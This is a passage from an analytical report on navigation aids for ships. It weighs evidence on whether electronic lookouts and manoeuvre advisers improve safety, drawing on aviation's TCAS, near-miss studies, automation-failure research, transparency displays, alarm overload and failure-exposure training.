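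Reliability is harder to compare. Michalski and Drozdowski measured whether pilots followed TCAS, not how often its advisories were right. But European regulators require one version of the software, so investigators can pool experience from thousands of aircraft. They also know some of the system's limits in advance. For example, TCAS withholds advisories at low altitude, and the NTSB is pressing to change the heights at which it does so. The IMO standards for radar and ARPA specify how well the equipment must track other ships, but not which turn an advisory system should recommend. The Gothenburg trials of AIM were far too small to reveal a rare dangerous recommendation.

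Finally, an officer who obeyed a bad recommendation would lack the kind of legal protection that a pilot gets from the duty to follow TCAS. A company that ordered its officers always to follow the adviser would be asking them to take responsibility for decisions they were not allowed to question.

Überlingen is a strong argument for deciding in advance what a ship's officer should do when two sources conflict. A sensible default is to slow down or, if there is room, make a large, early turn that is safe whichever source is right. Aviation's separation of traffic advisories from resolution advisories is also worth copying. A manoeuvre adviser's display should distinguish an early suggestion, which may still change, from a warning that the officer must act now.

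Shipping companies could also measure how officers respond to advice, as airlines do with TCAS, but they would need to define compliance carefully. An officer who makes a larger turn than recommended, or makes the recommended turn two minutes later, may have used the advice well. A crude measure could count both responses as non-compliance, much as Method A counted pilots who were still slowing their climb as flying the wrong way.

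Requiring officers to obey immediately might eventually suit a separate last-resort system that gave orders only when there was no time to check them. The ships involved would need compatible systems that coordinated their manoeuvres and allowed for how slowly a loaded ship turns. Regulators would also have to test the system in traffic with several ships, including some without it, and change the rules so that an officer could lawfully obey.

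## Do the aids make navigation safer once lost skill is counted?

Aids that help officers notice other ships probably do make navigation safer, but nobody has measured the benefit properly. In the largest field study, serious close encounters fell by 52% over a year's use of an electronic lookout. However, the study had no comparison group, and the supplier and an insurer wrote it. The harm from lost skill is harder to see. Experiments suggest that the more of a task an aid normally does, the worse people cope when it fails. Seafarers also fear that junior officers will never learn to judge traffic for themselves, but the evidence for this is much more opinion than measurement.

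### The case for an electronic lookout

Some collisions happen because nobody is using the information already on the bridge. Before the collision off Subic Bay, the anchored tankers' radar echoes had been visible for 40 minutes. Software that compared every radar echo with the AIS data and the camera picture could have raised an alarm long before impact, and it would work as well in the fourth hour of a watch as in the first.

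MAIB's view that people are poor at monitoring is a reason to give the machine part of the lookout's job, but also a reason to doubt that an officer will supervise the machine well. The officer's unaided judgement is also fallible, as navigators' many wrong predictions in the Gothenburg trials showed.

Recordings from the aid can also help companies coach their captains. At the shipowner Seaspan, Torsten Pedersen expanded the use of Orca AI's lookout system from limited trials to 100 ships. According to *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*, published in The Maritime Executive in September 2026, his team studied how captains manoeuvred when entering and leaving port, where mistakes have the worst consequences. The team gave captains feedback and recognised the exceptional ones. Some risky patterns came from decisions by local pilots, so Seaspan discussed the data with them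 too. The article mentions "immediate safety improvements" but gives no figures.

Other companies have used the data to change their instructions. The trade site Cargo Insights reports that Maran Tankers refined its guidance on speed and berthing schedules at the Chinese port of Ningbo.

This kind of coaching does not require officers to depend on the aid during a watch. A company could record the traffic and review it ashore without displaying any advice on the bridge, which would avoid most of the risk of over-reliance. But captains at Seaspan may also have manoeuvred more carefully because they knew the office was watching. If so, simpler recordings might have worked just as well. Pedersen himself expects no benefit on ships whose crews "are happy with just being on board".

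### Half as many close encounters

Orca AI (2026) published the 52% figure in April, jointly with the ship insurer NorthStandard. An earlier Orca AI study, which Cargo Insights summarises, had a similar design and result.

| | Earlier study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced it | Orca AI | Orca AI and NorthStandard |
| Ships | 107 | 139 |
| Distance sailed | More than 8 million nautical miles | More than 10.8 million nautical miles |
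| Periods compared | First three months of use and last three months of the year | Months 1–3 and months 10–12 after installation |
| Serious close encounters | From 3.3 to 1.4 a month per ship, a fall of 58% | Down 52% |
| Ships without the aid | None | None |

The 2026 study classified encounters by CPA, TCPA, how the COLREGs applied and traffic density. Orca AI's announcement does not give the limits the study used. The result depends on how the researchers combined those measures, because an encounter at 0.3 miles is alarming in the open ocean but close to the normal passing distance in the Sound between Denmark and Sweden.

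Falls this large are unlikely to be due to chance. If all 107 ships in the earlier study reported throughout, they had about 1,060 serious encounters in the first three months and about 450 in the last three. It is hard to work out what caused the change.

Both studies compared ships that had just received the aid with the same ships several months later. If the aid helped from the first day, this design would understate its benefit. If the unfamiliar system distracted crews at first, part of the later improvement was only a return to normal. By months 10–12, the season had also changed on every ship, and many officers had probably gone home and been replaced. Orca AI does not say whether the ships' routes and the traffic on them stayed comparable.

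Even the type of ship is unclear. Riviera, a trade publisher, describes all 139 as container vessels, but Ship Management International's *Joint Orca AI-NorthStandard study highlights strong impact of AI on navigational safety* describes them as "mixed types". Compare the Cloud, a technology site, points out that the study has no control group, but finds the consistent improvement across ships of different ages striking. That consistency suggests the result doesn't depend on old bridge equipment, but it doesn't rule out a change that affected the whole fleet, such as new company instructions.

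Serious encounters fell by 52% overall, but by only 36% in the North and Baltic Seas and 18% in the seas around China and Japan. They must have fallen by more than 52% elsewhere, or the ships must have spent less time in busy waters by the end of the year. If the second explanation is even partly right, some of the improvement came from a change in where the ships sailed.

Orca AI also found that crews used the system more in congested waters, and takes this as a sign that it has become part of normal bridge work. Usage figures alone can't show whether officers were consulting an extra source when they most needed one or looking at the screen instead of checking the radar and the view outside.

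A comparison group would help with most of these problems. Suppose serious encounters on similar ships without the aid fell from 3.3 to 2.5 a month over the same period, because of quieter traffic or better instructions. The aid could then account only for the drop from 2.5 to 1.4, a reduction of 44% instead of 58%. A company equipping 100 ships could create such a group at almost no cost by installing the aid in random order and using AIS records to compare the ships that had it with those still waiting.

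Shipping has plausibly become somewhat safer for reasons other than these aids. The insurer Allianz Commercial (2026) counts 2,818 reported incidents on ships over 100 gross tonnage in 2025, about 16% fewer than in 2024. But more than half were machinery damage or failure, so the total is weak evidence about navigation.

### Why researchers count near misses

Collisions would be a more convincing measure, but they are too rare. Allianz Commercial lists 260 for 2025. If the world has about 100,000 ships of that size and each report is counted as one ship, a group of 139 ships would have a collision about once every three years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate, researchers would need about 19,000 ship-years of data with the aid and as many without it. Orca AI's system is on more than 1,000 ships, according to Compare the Cloud. Collecting the data with the aid from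 1,000 ships would take almost two decades.

Near misses are therefore a reasonable substitute, provided that everyone defines them the same way and knows how they relate to collisions. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), aviation's fixed definition of a near mid-air collision is two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, and researchers estimate that fewer than one in ten such events is an actual collision. They calculate a "risk ratio", the probability of a near collision when a collision-avoidance system is used, divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.5 means that the system halves the risk.

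Orca AI's system was on board in both periods, so its result cannot be read as a risk ratio of 0.48. Researchers are studying the link between near misses and collisions at sea. A*STAR's *When close shaves save ships* (2026) describes a statistical method from Singapore that estimates collision risk by combining AIS data with expert review of close encounters. Until suppliers publish their limits and adopt a shared definition, customers cannot compare one company's 52% with another's.

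### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

Close encounters on ordinary voyages mostly show how people perform while an aid is working. The best-known summary of what happens when it stops working comes from laboratory research. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) recall their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation (DOA). The degree is higher when software does more of the task. As Manzey and colleagues explain, an alarm that identifies a specific danger has a higher degree than a general alarm, and one that also recommends a response has a higher degree still.

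For each study, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and how well people performed. A value of +1 means performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means it got worse each time. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. People also tended to know less about what was happening as automation increased, with an average correlation of −0.29.

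The evidence on workload was weaker. Of the 12 studies that asked people how hard they were working, six found that more automation reduced workload, two found that it increased workload, and four found no difference.

The trade-off looked steepest in the six studies that compared an aid that only supplied information with one that recommended what to do. The average in those studies was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The second figure should carry little weight because it appears to come from only two of the six, both by Manzey's group. If the pattern holds at sea, an officer using an electronic lookout should be better prepared for its failure than one using a manoeuvre adviser. Good results from lookout systems would then be weak evidence that advisers are safe.

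The analysis also used a coarse ranking method, which recorded whether differences were statistically significant but not how large they were. A company therefore cannot use it to estimate how much worse its officers would do. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 studies. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, have questioned whether the ranking method can support any conclusions about performance.

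Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The operators carried out test procedures with a computerised system that automated varying amounts of the work. More automation did not make them worse at handling faults, and one measure of their awareness improved.

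In their reply, Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computerised procedures kept working. On a ship, this would be like testing whether officers with a manoeuvre adviser can cope with a jammed rudder, when the worry is that they will follow the adviser when it is wrong. They add that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that the operators did report feeling less involved as automation increased.

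The objection about the type of failure is convincing. It makes the nuclear study weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect, but not evidence for it. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the effect carries over to complex work outside the laboratory.

### When the trade is worth making

In a hypothetical example, officers without an aid mishandle 200 of every 100,000 encounters, and officers with a working aid mishandle 50. The overall result then depends on how often the aid fails and how well the officers cope when it does.

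| Per 100,000 encounters | No aid | Reliable aid, practised officers | Less reliable aid, unpractised officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes while the aid works | – | 50 | 50 |
| Times the aid fails | – | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of failures that officers mishandle | – | 10% | 20% |
| Mistakes when the aid fails | – | 10 | 200 |
| Total mistakes | 200 | 60 | 250 |

In the first case with an aid, officers handle its failures far worse than they handle ordinary encounters without it, but the failures are so rare that total mistakes still fall by 70%. In the second, the aid increases total mistakes, because it is less reliable and the officers are out of practice. Either change alone would still leave fewer mistakes than having no aid. Practised officers with the less reliable aid would make about 150, and unpractised officers with the reliable one would make about 70. Skill therefore matters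 most on ships where the aid often fails, such as those trading in waters with many small boats or satellite jamming.

The totals also treat every mistake as equally dangerous. An aid may fail mostly in heavy rain or dense traffic, where a mistake is more likely to end in a collision. If a mistake during a failure were 15 times as dangerous as an ordinary one, even the reliable aid would bring no overall benefit.

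A study that counts all close encounters could easily miss this. With the reliable aid, 50 of the 60 mistakes occur while it is working, so the total mainly reflects routine performance. Orca AI and NorthStandard could learn more from their data by separately analysing the encounters in which the system missed or misjudged a vessel.

### Risk that moves

A review of accidents by the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, suggests that technology often shifts risk instead of removing it. The Institute published *The evidence, the gaps and the way forward* in September 2026 as the first report of its STEER project on how technology affects seafarers. The Maritime Executive published the Institute's summary of the findings in *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology*.

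Researchers reviewed 471 maritime casualties from 2005 to 2025. In 43.1%, at least one human-factor cause involved equipment or workplace conditions, a much broader category than over-reliance. They identified technology as the direct cause in only 35 cases, about 7%. Safety management had failed in 89% of those 35, and resources were inadequate in 77%. Crews misused, misunderstood or ignored the technology more often than the hardware broke down.

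These figures are good evidence that a poorly supported system can contribute to an accident. They are weaker evidence that risk has shifted from one kind of accident to another, because a review of accidents leaves out those that technology prevented. To show such a shift, researchers would need to find that one kind of accident became rarer and another more common after ships adopted an aid, and that the aid caused both changes.

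The Institute concludes that the technology can improve or weaken skill, depending on how companies design, introduce, support and maintain it. The largest gap in knowledge, according to *Introducing the STEER project*, an October 2025 article in the Institute's magazine, *Seaways*, is that developers test individual technologies rigorously but little is known about their combined effect on users. An officer may cope well with a camera system, a manoeuvre adviser and a route optimiser separately, but struggle when all three raise alarms at once. STEER will run for two and a half years and includes a worldwide survey of seafarers.

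### Skill that fades and skill that never forms

An experienced officer might become worse at judging encounters through lack of practice, and a cadet might never become good at it. Both problems differ from complacency, where an officer may still be able to work out whether two ships will collide but doesn't bother.

The measured losses come from short experiments. In the life-support simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, students who had worked with more automation tended to do worse when they returned to working by hand (correlation −0.82). But these students had only just learned the task and had used the aid for a few hours. The result shows that people can have trouble taking over from automation, but not that an officer with ten years' experience loses judgement over a six-month contract. The students who lost track of the next turn while an autopilot steered their ship had a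 different problem, since they could have found the turn by looking at the chart.

Lost practice may be a greater concern for junior officers. Suppose a junior officer must judge encounters with ten ships a day and spends 200 days a year at sea. Without an adviser, the officer gets 2,000 rounds of practice a year. If an adviser shows its answer first in nine encounters out of ten, the officer gets only 200, and needs ten years to get as much unaided practice as one year would otherwise provide. The company might not notice in the meantime, since even the novices in the trial by Martelli and colleagues got good results by copying an adviser's route.

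An aid could also speed up learning. With AIM's "play ahead" function, an officer gets feedback on a planned turn in seconds, instead of waiting 20 minutes for the ships to pass. But AIM forecasts movement in straight lines, so the officer would get good practice in geometry and little in anticipating what other people will do.

Seafarers see both possibilities. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed professionals and students through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch, and 31 had more than six years at sea.

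The respondents looked at still images of a simple encounter and then a crowded one, and wrote down what they would do. They then saw the same images with a recommendation from a "maritime assistant" and scores showing how much speed and rudder had influenced it. The assistant was always right. On average, the respondents neither strongly trusted nor distrusted it, and their trust was about the same in both scenarios. Most said it had not changed what they intended to do. This offers only limited reassurance about over-reliance, because their own answers were mostly right too, so the assistant gave them little reason to change their minds.

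In written comments, respondents said the assistant saved time, helped officers understand the traffic and gave young officers confidence. They worried about faulty sensors, satellite spoofing, extra alarms and sequences of encounters too complex for the software. They also feared that officers would come to depend on the assistant. One wrote that an officer "would stop thinking by himself", and another that "Junior officers no longer learn to judge traffic situations by their own".

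The comments about young officers conflict. If juniors gain confidence because the assistant's advice matches their own judgment, they may be learning to judge traffic well or to wait for confirmation. The survey cannot show which, because it measured attitudes and did not test anyone's skill before and after using an aid. Captains can see whether a junior looks at the screen first, but not how well that junior would have judged traffic after training without the assistant. The researchers found no significant difference in trust between age groups or levels of experience, but some groups had only ten people, so they could have missed one.

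Shipping companies could measure lost skill directly by testing officers with the aid switched off. Officers from ships with and without an adviser would handle the same simulated encounters before and after several months at sea, and cadets would do the same at the start and end of their training voyages. Some encounters should be ones where the adviser is known to give wrong advice. The difference between the groups would replace the guess in the table about whether officers mishandle 10% or 20% of an aid's failures.

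## Can explanations, confidence scores and better alarms help?

Explanations seem to help people accept good advice more than they help them reject bad advice. Confidence scores are most useful when a low score means the aid is probably wrong. Repairing faulty equipment could eliminate many needless alarms on ships, but nobody has shown how much this improves officers' responses to the remaining alarms.

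### What a display can reveal

Researchers call an aid "transparent" if its display lets people see what it is doing and why. The table uses the earlier crossing, in which the software gives the other ship's speed as 12 knots when it is really 10.

| What the display shows | Error it could help an officer catch |
|---|---|
| Raw data: the other ship makes 12 knots by AIS but 10 by radar | A faulty input |
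| Assessment: a crossing in which own ship gives way | A misclassified encounter, or a ship left out of the calculation |
| Intended action: a 10° turn, drawn on the chart | A turn too small for the other ship to notice, or one towards shallow water |
| Uncertainty: a CPA between 0.07 and 0.52 miles | A manoeuvre that is safe only if the data are exactly right |
| Rejected alternative: a 30° turn with a CPA of 1.55 miles | A poor trade-off, such as giving up a mile of clearance to save a few minutes |

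*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, adds information in three layers because showing everything at once could overload the officer. The first layer shows the decision and planned action, because a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision. In the paper's example, the radar screen shows the ship's track for the next 18 minutes, a 12° turn to starboard and the letters "GW" for "give way". The second layer highlights the ships that influenced the decision and shows where there is room to manoeuvre. The third identifies every ship detected and gives the status of the sensors. An officer who stops looking once the planned turn makes sense would miss the third layer, which is the most likely to expose a bad sensor.

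People can detect an aid's error from raw data only if the data conflict with its conclusion. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) distinguishes forecasts that fail because the software miscalculated from those that fail because the weather is hard to predict. Someone who sees the underlying data may spot a miscalculation, but when the weather was hard to predict, the data will have supported the forecast. Likewise, an officer could notice from the raw data that an aid has the wrong speed for another ship, but not that the ship will turn in five minutes.

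### Tests with navigators and students

For a doctoral thesis at the University of South-Eastern Norway, van de Merwe had 34 navigators supervise an autonomous collision-avoidance system. The experiment varied the system's transparency, meaning how much of its reasoning they could see, and the complexity of the traffic. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. The university's summary of the thesis, *Public defense* (2024), describes the effect as better understanding and awareness of the system. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) lists the experiment among studies of experts that generally found better performance with transparency.

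The study's traffic situations included no technical failures, and own ship was never in direct conflict with more than one vessel. The result is therefore encouraging evidence that navigators can follow what a working system is doing, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a system going wrong.

*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) did include poor advice. Seven final-year deck-officer students, each with at least two years' experience at sea, imagined that they were responsible for eight ships from a control centre on shore. When the system requested help, they went to a simulated bridge and had at least a minute before the ship needed to manoeuvre. The electronic chart showed a suggested track, which the autopilot would follow unless they intervened. An experienced navigator had drawn the tracks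 in advance, but the students thought a real system had produced them. In four of the eight scenarios a better manoeuvre was available, although none of the suggestions would have caused a collision.

On average, the students rated the system's reliability at 61 out of 100 and their comfort with relying on it for critical decisions at 44. Two students said that none of the suggestions had been misleading. The paper does not report how often the students followed the poor suggestions, so the ratings cannot show whether the display helped students recognise those suggestions as poor.

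A line on a chart may not be enough to explain a suggested track. In one case, two ships were approaching from starboard, and students thought the track passed ahead of both. It actually passed behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. The line showed where own ship would go, but not where the other ships would be by then. All seven students asked for a function to run the situation forward, similar to the one AIM already has. Four also wanted to know which COLREG rules the system had applied.

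Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* that students and licensed navigators preferred displays that helped them see what would happen next. But the extra information did not improve every level of situation awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. A clear preview may help officers spot a bad manoeuvre, but it may also make any manoeuvre seem already decided. Participants' preference for a display is therefore not enough to show that it makes them better supervisors.

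### Why this turn and not that one?

Jose and colleagues tried a display that shows less information. It compares the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with an alternative, such as the best available turn to port. For each comparison, it names the proposal's main advantage, which is called a contrastive explanation.

The proposal is the manoeuvre with the lowest total penalty. To explain the choice, the software looks for the individual penalty on which the proposal improves most over the other manoeuvre:

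$$f_{\text{exp}} = \arg\max_f\,[\,f(\text{other manoeuvre}) - f(\text{proposal})\,].$$

Here is a hypothetical case with small numbers.

| Penalty | Proposal: turn to starboard | Original route | Alternative: turn to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| Breaking the COLREGs | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Departure from planned course | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Change from previous command | 3 | 0 | 2 |
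| Total | 13 | 50 | 38 |

The proposal scores 38 points lower than the original route on collision risk and 10 lower on rule penalties, so the explanation concerns collision risk, which the display shows as the CPA for each track. Compared with the turn to port, the proposal scores 4 points lower on collision risk and 25 lower on rule penalties, so the display cites the relevant COLREG rule. The rule penalty decides between the two turns, which would otherwise tie at 13 points.

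The explanation is one-sided by design, because the software considers only penalties on which the proposal does better. It gives the officer the best argument for the proposal but does not mention that the turn to port would keep the ship closer to its planned course.

Four experienced officers watched videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and decided whether to accept the planner's proposal. They generally found the explanations useful for understanding the planner's reasoning and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to decide, perhaps because the display lacked ordinary ARPA and ECDIS functions.

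The officers' answers also suggested that explanations might slow their reactions, which Jose and colleagues interpret as a sign of higher workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first, simple encounter because the track was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest providing explanations on request. That would avoid clutter, but an officer who already trusts a wrong recommendation may see no reason to ask for an explanation.

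In one encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four officers declined the proposal. They wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that departed from a COLREG rule. So the explanations did not make them accept every proposal. But no officers judged the same encounters without explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations improved their decisions.

### A faithful explanation of a wrong answer

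The planner in this study worked from the other ships' exact positions. In the earlier crossing, it would be working from the wrong speed. A contrastive explanation would then justify the 10° turn by comparing its calculated CPA of 0.52 miles with a calculated CPA of zero on the original course. The turn would actually reduce the CPA from 0.54 miles to 0.07.

The explanation would describe the software's calculation accurately but still give the officer a false reason to turn. It could even be worse than no explanation, because an officer who might otherwise have questioned such a small turn would have two precise figures supporting it.

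Showing the range of possible CPAs for each turn would help more, because the officer would see that the 30° turn is safer whichever speed is right. But the software can show this range only if it detects that the speed is uncertain. If a faulty sensor supplies a single steady figure and nothing contradicts it, the range will be too narrow.

### Agreeing more is not the same as judging better

People may not use evidence of an error even when it is on the screen. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, asked 193 people to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated adviser recommended one of the vehicles, and was 65% reliable for half the participants and 90% reliable for the others. All participants saw the adviser's scores for each vehicle, and half also saw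 how it had adjusted those scores for hazards such as storms. If the adviser had left out a hazard, the hazard's symbol appeared on the map but not on the adviser's graph.

When a recommendation was correct, people using the more detailed display accepted it and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate in 94% of cases, compared with 88% for the less detailed display. They also decided faster and reported a lower workload. With the less reliable adviser, the extra detail made people less likely to reject good advice.

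The detailed display did not help people catch errors. With the 90% reliable adviser, they rejected 65% of wrong recommendations when using the detailed display and 67% when using the simpler one. They may have looked less closely because the adviser was usually right, or looked without understanding what they saw. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

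To tell whether a display improves judgement or just encourages agreement, researchers need to measure responses to right and wrong advice separately. Let $H$ be the share of right advice that people accept and $F$ the share of wrong advice that they accept. Signal detection theory combines these into two measures:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a lower $c$ means they are more inclined to agree with advice, right or wrong. The next table compares hypothetical displays for a choice between two options, with an adviser that is right 90% of the time.

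| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | $d'$ | $c$ | Correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 30% | 1.4 | −0.2 | 790 |
| More persuasive | 90% | 47% | 1.4 | −0.6 | 863 |
| Better at confirming right advice | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | −0.4 | 880 |
| Better at exposing wrong advice | 80% | 15% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 805 |

The persuasive display doesn't make people better at judging advice, but it increases correct decisions from 790 to 863 because most of the advice is right. In a study that measured only overall accuracy, it would rank above the last display, which halves the amount of wrong advice people accept. But the last display could easily be the best for collision avoidance, since following wrong advice was 500 times as bad as rejecting good advice in the earlier hypothetical case.

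*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* measured all of this with 131 students, who did a similar task with a 75% reliable adviser. Greater transparency raised $d'$ but also made the students more inclined to agree with the adviser. They accepted more of the right advice but did not reject more of the wrong advice, much like the third row of the table. An improvement in $d'$ may therefore leave the number of dangerous mistakes unchanged.

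A broader summary, Short's account of a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, is more favourable. The meta-analysis separated routine work from occasions when the automation failed. Researchers usually express effects in such studies in standard deviations, and consider 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Effect of more transparency | Routine work | Automation failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
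| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Errors | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency reduced errors whether or not the automation failed, but the reduction was less than half as large when it failed. Dependence also rose most when the automation failed. The averages for the three outcomes may come from different studies, so they do not prove that the extra dependence limited the benefit.

Rajabiyazdi was more cautious, because a meta-analysis of ten studies could not establish that transparency improves performance on average. The benefit may depend on the kind of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments on nuclear plant control. Transparency helped in the two experiments where software automated individual components, but not in the third, where software took over whole procedures. An advisory system whose track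 the autopilot then follows seems closer to the third case.

The benefit of transparency may also depend on the person. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), more transparency improved accuracy only for participants who scored higher on a measure of attention. If this holds at sea, a more transparent display may do little for a tired officer, even if it works well for a rested one.

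### When a confidence score changes the decision

The confidence score made no measurable difference in the Caskade experiment that Pharmer and colleagues reported. The 131 students also gained no overall benefit from a confidence score, although those who saw it clearly used it. Half of them were shown whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these meant 90% and 60%. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice.

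An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which the same paper describes, had a better result. Pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft were less prone to automation bias when they could see the aid's confidence change than when they knew only its overall reliability. But in that experiment, the advice was right 89% of the time when confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low.

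That difference matters because a score is most useful when it changes what the user should do. Suppose the user has two options and no other evidence, and high and low scores are equally common. If the aid is right 89% of the time when its score is high and 25% when its score is low, always following it gives the right answer 57% of the time, and doing the opposite when the score is low raises this to 82%. If the figures are 90% and 60%, always following the aid gives the right answer 75% of the time, and doing the opposite when the score is low reduces this to 65%.

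A low confidence score could still usefully prompt a ship's officer to take compass bearings or make a larger turn, but it should not be a reason to turn the other way.

### Thousands of alarms a day

An alarm may give an officer very little explanation, so its value depends heavily on how accurate it has been. False alarms make people respond less to warnings, and missed events make them less likely to trust that all is well when no alarm sounds, as in the drone experiment by Jackson and colleagues.

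Even a fairly accurate alarm can produce mostly false warnings when danger is rare. Suppose 1 tracked ship in 200 is dangerous, and an alarm sounds for 95% of dangerous ships and 5% of safe ones. For every 1,000 ships, it will sound about 55 times, and only about 5 of those warnings will be genuine, so an officer who assumes that the next warning is false will usually be right.

Real ships have many more alarms than this. Lloyd's Register, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, analysed more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships in *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) and concluded that most alarms had little operational value. According to MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026), fewer than half of the ships met a benchmark of under 30 alarms an hour. Some cruise ships had up to 2,600 a day,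 more than three times that rate. The highest peak was 4,691 alarms in ten minutes, nearly eight a second.

Nobody can assess eight alarms a second. Crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them, and some physically bypassed the circuits. On ships with unattended engine rooms, alarms disrupted 63% of rest periods, so crews who have learned to ignore alarms may also be too tired to respond to a real one.

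The 40 million events come from just over 2,000 days of data. If those days are the total for all 11 ships, the average is about 20,000 events per ship per day, so most of the events cannot have been separate alarms. The study also covered much more than navigation, and it did not test how officers respond to collision warnings.

An earlier Lloyd's Register study of bridge alarms found that the number per hour in the open sea had risen by 197% in nearly two decades, according to MarineLink's *Alarm Fatigue Taskforce Established* (2024). NAFSGreen's *Alarms on ships must be rationalised to support crew welfare* reports that the increase was 70% in coastal waters and only 6% in confined waters. The increase was therefore largest in the open sea, where a lone officer has most reason to rely on an alarm.

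Officers can reduce the number of alarms by setting a smaller CPA limit, but they then lose some genuine warnings too. The company can instead fix the faults that cause needless alarms, which need not make the system miss anything. In a pilot project on one cruise ship, engineers corrected valve installations, replaced faulty sensors and tuned existing systems. MarineLink reports that total alarms fell by almost 50% in six months without new technology. Lloyd's Register also calculated that dealing with the ten most frequent alarms could cut the total by nearly 40%, so a company can start without reviewing every alarm.

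Grading the alarms that remain may help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites experiments by Wiczorek, Manzey and colleagues in which people did better with an alarm that had an intermediate warning level than with one that was either on or off. Other researchers found no benefit from showing how certain an aid was. The findings may differ because the people who benefited had a second task and less time to check for themselves. Officers on a busy bridge are often in the same position.

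Removing needless alarms will reduce over-reliance only if officers start to take the remaining ones seriously. A company could test this by recording how long officers take to act on genuine warnings before and after the change. It should also test whether they notice a danger when no alarm sounds, because a quieter and more accurate system gives them more reason to assume that no alarm means no danger.

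## Which kinds of training reduce over-reliance?

Letting people experience an aid's failures is the best-supported method, but it prevents only some errors. In one experiment, trainees who had experienced the aid failing to raise an alarm were much less likely than others to overlook the next problem it missed, but just as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. A five-minute video about complacency seems to have helped navigators notice a drifting compass, although nobody has tested whether the effect lasts until the next day.

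A shipping company can warn officers about over-reliance, teach them how an aid works, let them experience its failures, or have them practise without it. A warning may make an officer more willing to check the aid, but it doesn't explain what to check it against. An officer who knows that a displayed CPA depends on the speed another ship is broadcasting also knows to look for a second measurement of that speed. Experiencing failures changes how often an officer expects the aid to be wrong, and practising without the aid maintains the officer's ability to manage without it.

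In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if preventing it means eliminating it, but later laboratory studies show that some training makes people check more and make some errors less often.

### An alarm that never sounds

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning with first-hand experience. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students, later excluding one, and used the same simulated life-support system as the experiments on wrong diagnoses. The students first spent a day learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they learned to use an aid that raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and listed what to do.

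The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and caught all ten for the rest. Everyone had to write down each fault they found, and after every 20 minutes the researchers told them how well they had done. This feedback was essential, because a trainee who overlooks a fault the aid missed and never hears about it will think the aid worked perfectly.

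The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened to verify a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
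| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

The percentages for missed alarms come from only about ten people in each group, but the difference between the groups at the first missed alarm is too large to attribute to chance. It had almost vanished by the second, because by then the students who had only received a warning had also experienced a failure. Students therefore seem to learn mostly from experiencing a failure, and the point of training is to make sure they first experience one in a simulator rather than at sea.

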